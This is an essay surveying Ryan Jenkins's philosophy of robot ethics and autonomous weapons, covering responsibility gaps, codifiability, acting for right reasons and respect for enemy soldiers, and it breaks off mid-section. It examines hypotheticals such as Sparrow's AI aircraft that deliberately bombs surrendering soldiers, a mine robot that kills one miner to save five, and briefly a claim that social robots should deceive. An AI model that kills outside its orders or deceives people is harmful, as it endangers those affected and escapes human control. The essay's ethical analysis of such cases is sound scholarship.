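# Ryan Jenkins on the ethics of robots, autonomous weapons and AI

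## Ryan Jenkins, Robot Ethics 2.0 and whether a robot can do wrong

Ryan Jenkins is a professor of philosophy at California Polytechnic State University (Cal Poly) in San Luis Obispo. He writes on military ethics, on emerging technologies such as robots and artificial intelligence, and on consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome. According to Cal Poly's profile *Ryan Jenkins*, he earned his doctorate at the University of Colorado Boulder, won his university's Distinguished Scholarship Award in 2025, and formerly co-chaired the robot ethics committee of the Robotics & Automation Society, part of the engineers' association IEEE. He also helps run Cal Poly's Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group, which the philosopher Patrick Lin founded and still directs. The group has published reports on predictive policing, driverless cars and cyberattacks in outer space,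 and has recently organised workshops on robot cooks.

Jenkins does much of his work with others, most often Duncan Purves of the University of Florida, who also has a doctorate from Boulder. He wrote a 2015 paper on machines and moral judgment with Purves and Bradley Strawser, and edited *Who Should Die?* (2017), a collection on killing in war, with Strawser and Mike Robillard.

Jenkins returns most often to weapons that choose their own targets. Their defenders expect them to kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do, since a machine does not tire or take revenge. Jenkins is willing to suppose that this is true, but he still finds the unease hard to overcome. He told Robyn Kontra Tanner in *Sleepwalking Into Our Future* that "it's very hard to say what is wrong with this kind of technology."

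### The terms of the debate

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human decisions. A drone that searches a valley for tanks and fires on the ones it finds would qualify, but one whose pilot picks each target on a screen would not.

Philosophers usually judge such weapons by just war theory, a tradition of moral rules on when states may start a war and how they may fight it. Repelling an invasion is the standard example of a just reason to go to war. Two rules govern the fighting. Discrimination requires fighters to target only combatants, so a gunner who shells a market breaks it. Proportionality forbids them to cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. A commander who destroys a full apartment block to kill one sniper breaks that rule, even though the sniper is a legitimate target.

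An in-principle objection to autonomous weapons is one that would still hold if the technology worked perfectly. The complaint that a weapon with poor sensors might mistake farmers for fighters is serious, but it is not an in-principle objection, because better sensors would answer it. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins test for this by asking whether an objection would still count against the weapons if they won a just war with the fewest possible casualties among civilians, enemy soldiers and one's own troops. Even an objection that passes may supply only a pro tanto reason, meaning a real moral reason that always counts but can be outweighed. For example, a promise to meet a friend for lunch gives you a pro tanto reason to go. You should break the promise to drive an injured stranger to hospital, but it still counts, so you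 owe your friend an apology.

Deontology, the opposite of consequentialism, is the view that some acts are wrong even when they would bring about the best outcome. A case involving a rescue robot in a mine illustrates the difference. A loaded wagon has broken loose and will kill five miners farther down the track. The robot is too light to stop the wagon, but it can push a sixth miner, who is standing safely to one side, into the wagon's path, which would kill him and save the five. If the rescuer were human, a consequentialist would tell him to push the miner, provided nothing else was at stake. Most deontologists would tell him not to. They can agree that one death is a better outcome than five and still deny that anyone may use a man's body to stop the wagon.

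Both are giving advice to a moral agent, a being that can recognise moral reasons, act on them and be held responsible. An ordinary adult is a moral agent, but a toddler is not, because toddlers can act but lack moral concepts, as Semler (2025) points out in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*. For Jenkins and his co-authors, whether a machine could ever be a moral agent depends on phenomenal consciousness, which means having experiences, so that there is something it is like to be that being. For example, a person who touches a hot stove feels pain, while a thermostat registers heat but presumably feels nothing.

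### Sparrow's responsibility gap

If a machine is not a moral agent, nobody can blame it. A responsibility gap occurs when a machine causes a wrongful harm and nobody can fairly be blamed for it. The term is usually traced to Andreas Matthias in 2004, but Jenkins answers the version in Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007).

Sparrow imagines an aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated AI, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the machine had reasons of a sort. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asks whom a court should try in this case, and argues roughly as follows.

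1. Nobody may wage war unless someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers cannot, unless they were negligent. They may have warned the buyer that the system could attack the wrong targets. And a machine that learns from experience will make choices they could neither predict nor control, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do.
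3. The commanding officer cannot. An officer who fires artillery accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place, but a weapon that really chooses its own targets makes decisions that the officer did not control.
4. The machine cannot. To hold it responsible, we would have to be able to punish it, and punishment requires something that can suffer.
5. There is no other plausible candidate.
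6. So nobody can justly be held responsible for deaths that the weapon causes, and it is wrong to wage war with it.

He compares the weapon to a child soldier. A child soldier acts independently enough that his officers do not control what he does, but he understands too little for anyone to punish him fairly.

The argument depends mostly on its first step. Sparrow defends this step partly by arguing that armies would fight very differently if they could never trace a war crime to a culprit. He also appeals to respect, saying that we treat the enemy like vermin if nobody answers for the decision to take a soldier's life.

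Critics dispute different parts of the argument. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, disputes the claim that no human can be held responsible for what the weapon does, and looks for that responsibility in the military chain of command. Jenkins and Purves instead imagine a weapon that has become a flawless replacement for a human soldier. It would never bomb a surrendering column, and as Skerker and colleagues restate the point, it is mysterious why it should matter that nobody would be to blame *if* it did. If Jenkins and Purves are right, the responsibility gap is not an in-principle objection, because good enough engineering would close it.

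The reply works better against the surrender case than against step 1. Sparrow's requirement covers every death in war, including lawful ones, and a flawless weapon still kills people. He thinks the family of a dead soldier is entitled to know who decided to kill him and why. But holding the officer responsible was unfair because he might be blamed for crimes he never chose. If the weapon commits no crimes, that unfairness mostly disappears, and the officer can answer for the lawful deaths as he would for those from any other weapon. So the reply probably succeeds for a perfect machine, but no army has one. For a weapon that sometimes errs, the gap remains a reason against using it, though that reason may not outweigh the lives the weapon might save.

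### The book

Sparrow treats the lack of a moral agent as a problem about blame. Ten years later, Jenkins, Purves and Brian Talbot started from the same lack and asked how a machine that can't be blamed ought to behave. Their chapter, "When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing", appeared in *Robot Ethics 2.0: From Autonomous Cars to Artificial Intelligence* (Oxford University Press, 2017), which Jenkins edited with Patrick Lin and Keith Abney.

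The book is a sequel to *Robot Ethics: The Ethical and Social Implications of Robotics*, which Lin, Abney and George Bekey edited in 2012. The new book's editors thought much had changed in five years, and Antea Anđelić's review, *Patrick Lin, Ryan Jenkins and Keith Abney (eds.), Robot Ethics 2.0* (2017), lists some of their reasons. Activists had started the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013 and the Campaign Against Sex Robots in 2015, and police in Dallas had turned a robot into a mobile bomb to kill a suspect. Self-driving cars had become important enough to serve as a case study throughout the collection. The editors also wanted a more diverse set of contributors than in 2012, and a book that policymakers could use.

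*Robot Ethics 2.0* has 24 chapters, six in each of four parts. The first part covers moral and legal responsibility, mostly for driverless cars, including who chooses a car's ethical settings and who pays when it hurts someone. It opens with Vikram Bhargava and Tae Wan Kim's method for choosing between ethical theories when nobody is sure which is true. The second part is about trust. Alexis Elder writes about robot companions for autistic children, and Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell argue that a good social robot needs to be able to deceive. The third part is about love and war. It covers sex robots and military robots, and includes the chapter by Talbot, Jenkins and Purves. The fourth part is about the future, including tests for the moral status of artificial beings, superintelligence and robots in space. It ends with Jai Galliott's chapter on what to make of the Unabomber's hostility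 to technology.

In a favourable review of *Robot Ethics 2.0* for The Philosophers' Magazine, Ken Daley and Robert J. Howell called the contributors "concerned but not alarmist" and offered the book as an answer to people who doubt that philosophy can be relevant. They explained its importance with a thought experiment, inspired by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which humanity is about to meet a superintelligent alien civilisation that will faithfully follow any code we write for it. The code has to be specific, so "be good to us" is not enough. Writing it would surely take priority over almost everything else in politics. Anđelić recommended the collection as a starting point but noted that the 2012 volume had already covered most of its topics. Both reviews are short surveys of the whole book. They report what Talbot, Jenkins and Purves conclude, and Daley and Howell call the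 chapter "philosophically rich", but none of the reviewers tests the argument.

### When robots should do the wrong thing

Engineers who want a robot to handle moral choices have to decide which moral theory to put into it. Talbot, Jenkins and Purves ask whether engineers should sometimes choose a theory they think is false.

They begin with what the robot is. In a sentence that Anđelić quotes, they hold that robots without phenomenal consciousness "lack the mental capacities required for agency". Jenkins and Purves fill in the reasoning in their later paper with Skerker. To act for a reason, on the most plausible accounts, one needs mental states such as beliefs and desires, and those in turn probably require some kind of consciousness. Take the robot in the mine. Its cameras register the wagon, its software compares two numbers, and its arm moves. If the robot has no experiences, then on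 this view nothing in it amounts to wanting the five miners to live. (Semler, who counts the chapter among the views that make consciousness a condition of moral agency, rejects that condition.)

They conclude that deontological evaluations do not apply to what the robot does. Deontological constraints apply only to agents. One such constraint forbids an agent to kill a man, whatever good would come of it. If a rolling boulder knocked the sixth miner onto the track and he died, nobody would think the boulder had broken a duty. The robot is far more complicated than a boulder, but if it is not an agent, it cannot break a duty either.

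Talbot, Jenkins and Purves are making a claim about whether a robot has duties, which is a separate question from what rules its software follows. *The Robots of Deon* (2026), a post on a philosopher's blog, describes how programmers might make a military robot accept surrender by defining surrender in terms its sensors can detect and then coding the response. Because such a robot follows rules, the post says, deontological ethics would seem to control it. That is right in the sense that the rules have deontological content. But a robot can run a rule against killing prisoners without having any duty to spare them, much as a lock can keep out burglars without having a duty to protect the house.

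Without those constraints, only outcomes matter, and five deaths are worse than one whether a person, a robot or a boulder causes them. The conclusion, as Daley and Howell report it, is that a robot ethics ought to be consequentialist, so the mine robot should push. That would hold even if deontologists are right about people, so a robot could be right to do something that would be wrong for a human rescuer.

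The word "should" is a problem here, because consequentialism is also a theory of how agents ought to act. If the robot cannot have a duty to spare the sixth miner, it is hard to see how it could have a duty to save the five. The claim makes better sense as a judgment that the outcome would be better if the robot pushed. But only the people who build the robot can act on that judgment.

### From the robot to its builder

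Those people are moral agents, and the constraints apply to them in full. Talbot, Jenkins and Purves recognize this, arguing that robots ought to be consequentialist but that it does not follow that humans may create such robots. Even if a robot does no wrong by pushing, and pushing has the better result, engineers may still be wrong to build a robot that pushes.

The boulder shows why that inference fails. Suppose an engineer on the hillside sees the wagon coming and levers a boulder loose, intending it to knock the sixth miner onto the track. The boulder does nothing wrong. If deontologists are right, the engineer does, and he cannot excuse himself by pointing out how innocent the boulder is. A robot puts software and perhaps several years between the engineer's decision and the miner's death. It is not obvious that either makes him innocent. (For a consequentialist the puzzle never comes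 up. If building the robot has the best results overall, counting malfunctions and frightened miners, then engineers should build it.)

Still, the man on the hillside has picked out his victim, while the robot's builder writes a general policy long before anyone knows who will be standing where. Suppose six miners work the tunnel, such an accident is going to happen, and each miner is equally likely to be in any of the six positions. Each has a one in six chance of dying if the robot pushes and a five in six chance if it stands by. Before the shift starts, each of them has a strong reason to want the robot that pushes. If the builder asked them and they all agreed, the man who ended up on the track would have much less reason to complain.

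The same odds would favour a standing order telling human rescuers to push, and many deontologists would reject that order. Someone who wants to defend the robot but not the order has to explain the difference. The natural answer is that the order requires a person to do something wrong, while the robot leaves no one in that position. This helps only if the wrong of pushing lies in the pusher's willingness to use another man as a tool. If it lies instead in violating the sixth miner's claim not to be used, the robot's lack of a mind does not answer his complaint, which is against whoever put the robot there. The odds also depend on the risk being spread evenly. A signalman who always stands beside the track bears the danger for everyone else, and a visitor was never asked to accept it.

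Public opinion may push builders the other way. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About*, Malle and Scheutz report further evidence from three studies that people judge robots and humans differently in moral dilemmas, blaming robots more for inaction. A company whose robot stood by while five miners died might face more anger than it expected. But this does not show that the sixth miner has no claim against the company if the robot pushes him.

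So a builder who accepts deontological constraints may have good reason to install a rule against pushing, because of his own duties, even though the rule could never bind the robot. This reasoning works as long as the builder can foresee what the machine will do. In the mine he can, because he wrote the policy. Sparrow's aircraft is a harder case because it learned from experience, and nobody wrote a policy of bombing men who surrender. If the aircraft cannot do wrong, any wrong done to those soldiers must lie in a human decision to build it or send it, and the people who made that decision did not know what it would do.

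## A weapon that follows the rules without moral reasons

Bombing men who are trying to surrender, as Sparrow's aircraft does, is an obvious crime. Suppose instead that a weapon obeys the laws of war at least as well as a good soldier. It spares prisoners, holds its fire when there are too many civilians nearby, and can tell an ambulance from an armoured truck. Many people would still not want it deciding whom to kill. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) try to explain why in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*.

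They thought the usual objections to autonomous weapons either relied on faults that engineers might fix or would count just as much against driverless cars, which most people welcome. They offered two objections of their own. The first is that nobody can write moral judgment down as rules, so a programmed machine cannot exercise it. The second is that even a machine that always made the right decision would not make it for the right reasons, because a machine does not act for reasons at all.

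### Can anyone write moral judgment down?

The first objection is that the codifiability thesis is false. According to a definition quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the thesis is that universal rules could capture the true moral theory, and that even a person with no moral education could apply them competently in any situation.

Proportionality shows why someone might doubt that such a weapon is possible. Suppose a commander wants to destroy a bridge that enemy tanks will cross tomorrow, and a family lives beside it. The rule doesn't specify how many civilian lives a bridge is worth. A programmer could add a table of values, but the table might not account for the bridge also being the only road to a hospital, or for a ford a mile upstream that the tanks could use instead. John McDowell argued in 1979 that however subtle a moral code was, anyone who applied it mechanically would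 eventually get an answer that struck him as wrong. Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that good moral thinking depends on general principles.

Philosophers who favor moral principles mostly agree that principles are not enough. John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, wrote that any rules of conduct people frame will need exceptions. Brad Hooker, who thinks an act is right if the best set of rules allows it, says that working out whether a rule applies can take imagination and interpretation. If so, a machine would need judgment to apply its rules, and adding more rules would not give it that judgment.

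Purves and colleagues leave open whether judgment requires phenomenal consciousness, practical wisdom, or the ability to adjust one's principles and one's verdicts about cases until they fit together. They think no program could provide any of these, and they cite Hubert Dreyfus, who argued for decades that formal rules could not reproduce human know-how.

1. A machine can exercise moral judgment only if someone can write moral judgment down as rules.
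2. Nobody can do that.
3. So a machine cannot exercise moral judgment.

They spend most of their effort on step 2, but step 1 is weaker. It was already doubtful in 2015, because machine learning lets a system find its own patterns in a large set of cases. It fits the leading AI systems of 2026 even less well. Developers give such a system a procedure for learning, and most of its behaviour comes from the examples they train it on. Developers may also describe the values they want the system to have in ordinary language, and train it to behave in ways that fit the description. Such a description is not the kind of code McDowell had in mind, because it can use words like "harm" and "fair" without defining them, and the system has to apply them to cases the writers never thought of.

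A computer running a trained network still follows instructions, but they are arithmetic, and none of them is a moral principle. A human brain likewise presumably obeys the laws of physics, but nobody takes this to mean that the person is applying a moral code. Semler answers the paper similarly. She says that if codifiability is the problem, it is a problem with how people program machines, and that an agent without consciousness could deliberate much as humans do.

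The first objection can therefore fail even if McDowell was right about morality. Purves and colleagues accept that they may be mistaken, but point out that if they are right, their claims hold for every future machine. That makes their objection an in-principle one, but it doesn't make step 1 more likely to be true.

A system trained on examples may handle the bridge well and the next case badly, and its engineers cannot look up the rule it used. More testing would help with that, but testing alone may never be enough to tell whether a system that gives the right answers is responding to moral reasons or has only learned to imitate people who do.

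### Two soldiers who obey the rules

The second objection applies even if the machine passes every test. A soldier aims at a doorway, sees a child there and lowers his rifle. The child is his reason for not firing. On T. M. Scanlon's account, this means roughly that he has a belief-like attitude that the child's presence counts against shooting. On Mark Schroeder's, the child's presence strikes him as important when he thinks about shooting. Purves and colleagues think a weapon has neither attitude when its camera detects a small human shape and its software blocks the shot. They disagree here with Sparrow, who had been willing to say that such machines have "beliefs" and "desires", at least in quotation marks.

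To show why reasons matter even though the child lives either way, they imagine two soldiers who fight for a country repelling an invasion and follow the rules of discrimination and proportionality. One is a racist who has long wanted to kill members of the ethnic group that most of the invaders belong to, and he joins the army because the war gives him a chance to do it. The other is a sociopath. He hates nobody and doesn't enjoy killing, but he doesn't see the harm a bullet would do as a reason not to fire it. He joins perhaps because he loves following orders. They argue that if it seems wrong to send these men to kill, it should also seem wrong to send an autonomous weapon, which is like the sociopath.

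Purves and colleagues connect this to the requirement of right intention in just war theory, which goes back to Augustine. A state that goes to war must do so because of its just cause. A government that repels an invasion only as an excuse to seize its neighbour's oilfields has a just cause but not a right intention. They extend the requirement to individual soldiers and to each decision to kill, and cite Thomas Nagel and Peter Asaro in support.

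Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, rejects the extension. Soldiers act under orders, and he thinks it is plausibly enough if their commanders give those orders with the right intention. Jenkins and his co-authors had considered a similar reply, that soldiers act only in an official capacity, and answered it by comparing soldiers to police officers. People care why an officer made an arrest, even a lawful one that was part of her job. This is a good answer for the racist soldier, but it less clearly covers the weapon, which has no bad motive to object to.

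*Deploying Racist Soldiers* (2018) makes a more basic criticism of the paper, that it confuses what makes an agent good with what makes an act good. On this view the racist is a bad man, but he may do nothing wrong when he shoots an invader. The paper it criticizes tries to show that motives can change the act itself, using an example from Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum. Giving Mary flowers to cheer her up is generous, but giving her the same flowers only to make her boyfriend jealous is spiteful. If a florist's computer sent her the flowers by mistake, that would be neither generous nor spiteful, and it seems odd to say that anything went morally wrong because nobody meant well. The example therefore supports the objection to the racist better than the objection to the machine.

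Young (2022) replies in *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* that a machine that cannot act for the right reason cannot act for the wrong one either, whereas real soldiers sometimes kill out of hatred or because a friend died the day before. He thinks it better to deploy machines that can never act for a wrong reason than ordinary troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for a right one. Judged on reasons alone, only ideal troops would be preferable to the machines, and the lives that the machines saved might outweigh even that advantage.

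His conclusion holds only if bad reasons count for more than good ones. Otherwise, an army of mostly conscientious soldiers might still be morally preferable to one with no motives at all. There is some case for weighing reasons this way. A police force would probably dismiss an officer who was racist on Fridays, even if he was fair-minded from Monday to Thursday. But people do not usually think that a decent soldier's good reasons count for nothing.

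### Who fails to act for the right reasons?

A further difficulty is that Jenkins himself, with Talbot and Purves, held in 2017 that moral constraints do not bind a robot without consciousness. If so, a weapon cannot violate a requirement to act for the right reasons, and the failure must belong to whoever sends it.

Purves and colleagues partly anticipate this in their 2015 paper. An army that recruits thousands of people will end up with a few sociopaths, however carefully it screens them. They find that regrettable, but they think a policy of deploying sociopaths in large numbers would be much worse, and they say that deploying autonomous weapons would be a policy of that kind. Dombrovszki replies that the likeness to a sociopath is intended, because armies want weapons without moral feelings so that their directions are followed exactly. That explains why an army might want such weapons,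 but it is unlikely to reassure someone who objects to the policy.

A harder reply is that a commander can have excellent reasons for sending a weapon. Artillery shells have no reasons, and nobody thinks that a gunner does wrong merely because of that. The authors would say that an autonomous weapon is different because it *chooses* whom to kill. But if choosing only means that software sorts targets into two groups, it is not obvious why the software needs a moral reason. If it means choosing as a soldier does, the weapon seems to have reasons after all.

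Perhaps the objection should be about the officer. He decided to send the weapon into the valley, but he never decided to kill the particular man it found there. The weapon selected that man but could not understand how serious that was. So nobody who understood what it means to kill him decided to do it. This seems to be the best version of the argument, and in 2020 Jenkins and Purves, with Skerker, reworked their case around the respect soldiers owe one another.

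### How much the objection weighs

Autonomous weapons might still be better than soldiers at killing only the right people. Purves and colleagues distinguish three kinds of mistake. An empirical mistake is about the facts, as when a soldier takes a farmer's shovel for a rifle. A moral mistake is a failure of moral judgment, as when a soldier knows that the man is a farmer but thinks it fine to shoot him anyway. A practical mistake is a failure to carry out a sound decision, as when a soldier fires at a truck two seconds late, after it has reached a school. They accept that machines might make fewer empirical and practical mistakes, since machines process more information than people can and react faster. But they think a machine could not use moral judgment to guide its actions.

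Suppose a soldier has sound moral judgment but is slow and often misreads what he sees, so he picks the wrong target in 20 of every 100 strikes. A machine with no moral judgment picks the wrong target in 5. If each wrong strike kills one civilian, 15 more civilians die per 100 strikes when the army sends the soldier instead of the machine. In return, the 80 strikes that hit the right targets are carried out by someone acting for the right reasons.

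That choice would be hard to defend to the families of the 15. Most people would probably send the sociopathic soldier too, with some reluctance, if he had the machine's 5% error rate. If an ordinary soldier and the machine both made 5 mistakes in 100, the machine's lack of moral reasons might be enough to favour the soldier.

The authors say there is a strong pro tanto reason against letting autonomous weapons make life-or-death decisions. They do not argue for an absolute ban, because that reason could be outweighed if the weapons were significantly better, morally, than human soldiers. They apply this to landmines. An ordinary mine kills whoever steps on it. A smarter mine that could recognise soldiers and spare everyone else would be open to their objection in a way the ordinary one is not, because it would choose its victims without the right reasons. Yet they concede that it would be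 a moral improvement in one important respect, since ordinary mines so often kill civilians.

Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, argues that there is very good reason to think the argument unsound. He presents it as an argument that deploying the weapons is impermissible, which is a stronger claim than that there is a pro tanto reason against deploying them. Both versions fail if soldiers have no duty to act for the right reasons. But the reply that the weapons would save many lives defeats only the stronger version.

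### Do driverless cars fail the same test?

A driverless car may one day have to choose between hitting a cyclist and swerving into a wall with its passenger inside. Like an autonomous weapon, it would make that choice without moral reasons. Purves and colleagues wanted an objection to autonomous weapons that did not also apply to such cars, so they point to two differences. People build cars to carry passengers safely, whereas killing is part of a weapon's purpose. Life-or-death choices would also be rare for a car but constant for a weapon.

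Dombrovszki is not persuaded by either. He thinks only accidental civilian deaths should count in the comparison, since combatants are legitimate targets in a just war, and this makes the gap between cars and weapons much smaller. He also asks how many lethal decisions a machine may make before the objection applies. As for purpose, an army in a just war may deploy autonomous weapons to protect civilians and end the fighting sooner, which are also good purposes.

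His way of counting assumes that soldiers don't need the right reasons for lawful killings. The authors think they do, so on their view every enemy soldier the weapon kills belongs in the count. He is right that frequency can't mark a sharp line between the two machines, but the objection doesn't need one if it is only pro tanto. The same reason could apply to both machines. It would weigh very little against a car that makes one such choice in several million miles and prevents many crashes, but it might weigh a lot against a weapon that makes such choices every day.

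The authors are prepared to accept something like this. They say that if their distinction fails, they are not very worried about ruling out driverless cars as well, because any machine that makes life-or-death decisions should have to meet a high standard, and perhaps none could. That is consistent, but it gives up part of their aim, which was to explain why people fear the weapons and look forward to the cars.

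### Could a machine without experiences have moral reasons?

So far the second objection has relied on the claim that machines cannot act for reasons, usually because they lack phenomenal consciousness. In her paper, Semler argues at length against this reasoning, claiming that an agent could have the main capacities that moral agency requires without having any experiences.

Semler argues that beliefs and desires need not feel like anything. You can believe that Switzerland is a country, and pack your passport because of it, without the belief feeling like anything. A teacher can want a marker to write on the whiteboard without longing for it. On most theories, Semler says, a state counts as a belief or a desire because of what it does, such as representing the world or leading to action. A machine could have states that do the same things. If it believed that helping a stranger was right,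 wanted to do what was right, and helped the stranger as a result, it would have acted for a moral reason.

A natural worry is that an agent that has never felt pain cannot really understand why cruelty is wrong. Semler accepts that such an agent would not know what pain feels like. But it could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do, and she thinks this is enough for it to know its obligations. Raffaele Rodogno has argued that without moral emotions nobody fully grasps what "morally wrong" means. He compares someone without them to a blind woman with a device that tells her the light frequency of whatever she touches. She could work out most of what sighted people know about red, but she would not grasp how colours affect people's moods. Semler answers that the woman still has the concept of red and could also learn how colours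 affect moods.

Carissa Véliz objects that a moral agent has to "feel the pull" of a reason. But people often do the right thing when they feel little, or when their feelings pull the other way. Semler's test is whether the agent would have acted differently if the morally relevant facts had been different. Someone dividing money between two people should change her mind on learning that one has stolen from the other. The same test applies to the weapon at the doorway. If it holds its fire only when its camera detects a small shape, it will shoot even when a soldier radios that a child is behind the door. A weapon that held its fire in both cases, and in others its makers had never thought of, would be closer to treating the child's presence as a reason not to fire.

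How closely Semler's imagined agent resembles the sociopath depends partly on what is wrong with the sociopath. Jenkins and his co-authors suppose that psychopaths cannot appreciate moral reasons, though they note that the research also fits the view that psychopaths recognise moral facts but aren't moved by them. Semler's agent recognises the facts and acts on them, so it is unlike a psychopath on either view. Some people will still feel that it is only a very well-behaved psychopath, because it doesn't care what happens to anybody. That objection is about its lack of feeling, and it needs an argument that a being without feelings can't have reasons.

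None of this applies to the weapons that Purves and colleagues were writing about, which could select targets but could not play chess or diagnose an illness. A machine with such narrow abilities has no concept of a promise or a right, so it could not pass Semler's test. If she is correct, the second objection holds for weapons like that but not for every possible machine, so better engineering might eventually answer it.

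### If the machine is conscious

Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, argue that trying to fix this by building a machine with a richer mind leads to a different problem. A machine that is not conscious would probably lack capacities that people use to make moral decisions, such as empathy. A conscious machine might have them, but it might also have moral standing, meaning that its own interests would count morally. If it did, its makers would have created someone to do their bidding. Jenkins and Purves conclude that either way, programming AI to make moral decisions reliably will be seriously difficult.

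Moral standing would not automatically make it wrong to send a conscious machine to war, since states send human soldiers, who also have moral standing. But a volunteer has agreed to serve, whereas the machine's makers chose its desires before it existed. If they made it eager to fight, its eagerness would not show that it had agreed to anything, and it would be more like a brainwashed conscript. Moral standing would also weaken one of the main reasons for using autonomous weapons, which is to keep soldiers out of danger. If the machine's life counts too, sending it into a minefield in a soldier's place only changes who takes the risk.

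Semler's unconscious moral agent avoids the dilemma if only conscious beings have moral standing, because it could act for moral reasons and using it would exploit no one. But some philosophers may think that any being that can recognise moral reasons and act on them deserves respect for that ability alone. An army that ordered such a machine to its destruction would then owe it a justification, even though it felt nothing.

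## Whether being killed by a machine wrongs an enemy soldier

An autonomous weapon flies over a front line, finds an enemy artilleryman loading his gun, identifies him correctly and kills him with a missile. No civilians are nearby, and he has not tried to surrender. If a human pilot had fired the same missile, few people would think she had wronged him. It is hard to see what complaint he could have against the officer who sent a machine instead.

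Jenkins has defended two answers. In 2016 he and Purves argued that autonomous weapons were not different enough from ordinary long-range weapons to give an enemy soldier a special complaint. In 2020 he, Purves and Michael Skerker of the US Naval Academy argued that an officer who uses such a weapon against a soldier violates the soldier's rights.

### Nagel on respecting an enemy

The 2016 answer was a reply to Sparrow in *Ethics & International Affairs*. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, had conceded that in battles at sea or between armoured columns, a machine might pick out military targets more reliably than people do. He still felt that something was wrong with sending one to kill, and he looked for an explanation in Thomas Nagel's essay "War and Massacre" (1972).

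Nagel held that war is a relation between people. He thought that whatever you do to a person on purpose "must be aimed at him as a subject", and that hostility towards someone has to be a response to something about him. People owe each other this, in his view, even while they are trying to kill each other. A soldier who shoots at a machine-gunner is responding to what the gunner is doing, whereas a general who shells the gunner's home town to make him lose heart is using his neighbours to get at him.

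Sparrow worried that this relation is missing when an autonomous weapon picks a target, because the machine is not a person and the officer who launched it never decided that this particular artilleryman should die. But he recognized that this argument treats the robot as the killer. If the robot is only a tool, the relation that matters is between the officer and the artilleryman, and it can exist even if the officer doesn't know who the artilleryman is. A missile officer who fires at coordinates 1,000 kilometres away seldom knows whom he will kill, and when a soldier buries a mine, it is not yet determined who will step on it.

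Sparrow also argued from convention. Mutilating a dead soldier is a war crime because it expresses contempt, even though it causes him no pain, and what counts as contempt depends partly on what people regard as contempt. He cited a survey that found strong public hostility to letting robots kill people, and concluded that most people already see such killing as treating the enemy like vermin. If so, an officer who sends a robot expresses disrespect even if the robot is only his tool. Sparrow admitted that relying on convention made the case against the weapons much weaker than their critics might like, but he thought it was enough to justify a treaty banning them.

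### Are other long-range weapons any different?

Jenkins and Purves (2016), in a reply also called *Robots and Respect*, said that the distinction between autonomous weapons and accepted ones was illusory. They wrote that if a missile officer can respect people he will never see, it is unclear why an officer who launches an autonomous weapon cannot. They added that if an army may send soldiers to attack a position, and autonomous weapons would kill fewer civilians there, sending the weapons fits an intuitive understanding of respect.

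A more accurate weapon mostly benefits people other than the artilleryman. It shows more concern for his parents if they live near the gun, but he dies either way. As Skerker and colleagues point out, a weapon that is better at recognising surrender and serious wounds could help him by giving him more assurance that nobody will kill him once he has stopped fighting. They also suspect that Sparrow missed the force of Nagel's argument, which is mainly about why the target was chosen. Attacking a man because he became a soldier shows him more respect than attacking him for his ethnicity, and a sophisticated weapon could probably respond to that difference. *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* makes the related point that an attacker who ignores the difference between civilians and soldiers also ignores the civilians' choice not to fight.

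Scholars still disagree about whether any weapon is accurate enough. Some critics doubt that a machine could detect the subtle signs that a soldier is surrendering, but *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) calls modern autonomous weapons a step towards less brutal wars, despite their limitations. *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) criticises scholars who refuse to compare machines with human soldiers.

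Sparrow has his own reservation about that comparison, which is that a soldier who negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse himself by saying that other soldiers kill three. We can reasonably demand that he kill none. That seems right about the soldier, but a commander choosing between two units that will both make mistakes has to compare them, and it would be strange to send the worse one out of respect for the people it will kill.

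### Weapons that are evil in themselves

Sparrow's rejoinder, *Robots as "Evil Means"?* (2016), defends the idea that some weapons are *mala in se*, or evil in themselves. He finds fault with the usual explanations, which are that such weapons cannot spare civilians or that they cause too much suffering. An army can keep civilians safe from mines by laying them in a marked and fenced field around a base, and many weapons that nobody calls evil in themselves cause as much suffering. Sparrow thinks that some weapons are evil because using them fails to acknowledge the humanity of the people they kill. He doesn't treat this as an absolute moral prohibition. In a footnote he suggests that using such a weapon is "a moral tragedy even if it saves lives", which is close to saying that there is a strong pro tanto reason against it.

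Skerker and colleagues were unconvinced, because poison gas and napalm are cruel to their victims, whereas a robot can kill with an ordinary bullet. Sparrow had partly anticipated this objection in his original article. He said that if the robot is the officer's tool, then the officer's weapon is the whole robot and not just the missile it fires, so the robot can be illegitimate even if the missile is not. That is fair, but it doesn't show that using the robot is disrespectful, and Sparrow still relies on public feeling for that claim.

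People may dislike autonomous weapons mainly because they expect the weapons to shoot the wrong people. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a survey covering nine countries, tries to isolate opposition in principle by measuring whether people agree that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, that autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms, and that using them is morally unacceptable. But someone who expects the weapons to kill civilians could agree with all three statements for that reason alone. A better test of Sparrow's claim would ask people to suppose that the weapon hits only enemy soldiers. Even if they still objected, they might later get used to the weapons, which would weaken his argument from convention.

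### Why soldiers may kill each other

Skerker, Purves and Jenkins came to think that Sparrow was right about the disrespect but had not found its source. They first explain why a *human* enemy may kill the artilleryman by appealing to the moral equality of combatants. This is the doctrine that ordinary soldiers on both sides of a war have the same permission to attack each other and are equally open to attack, whichever side has the just cause.

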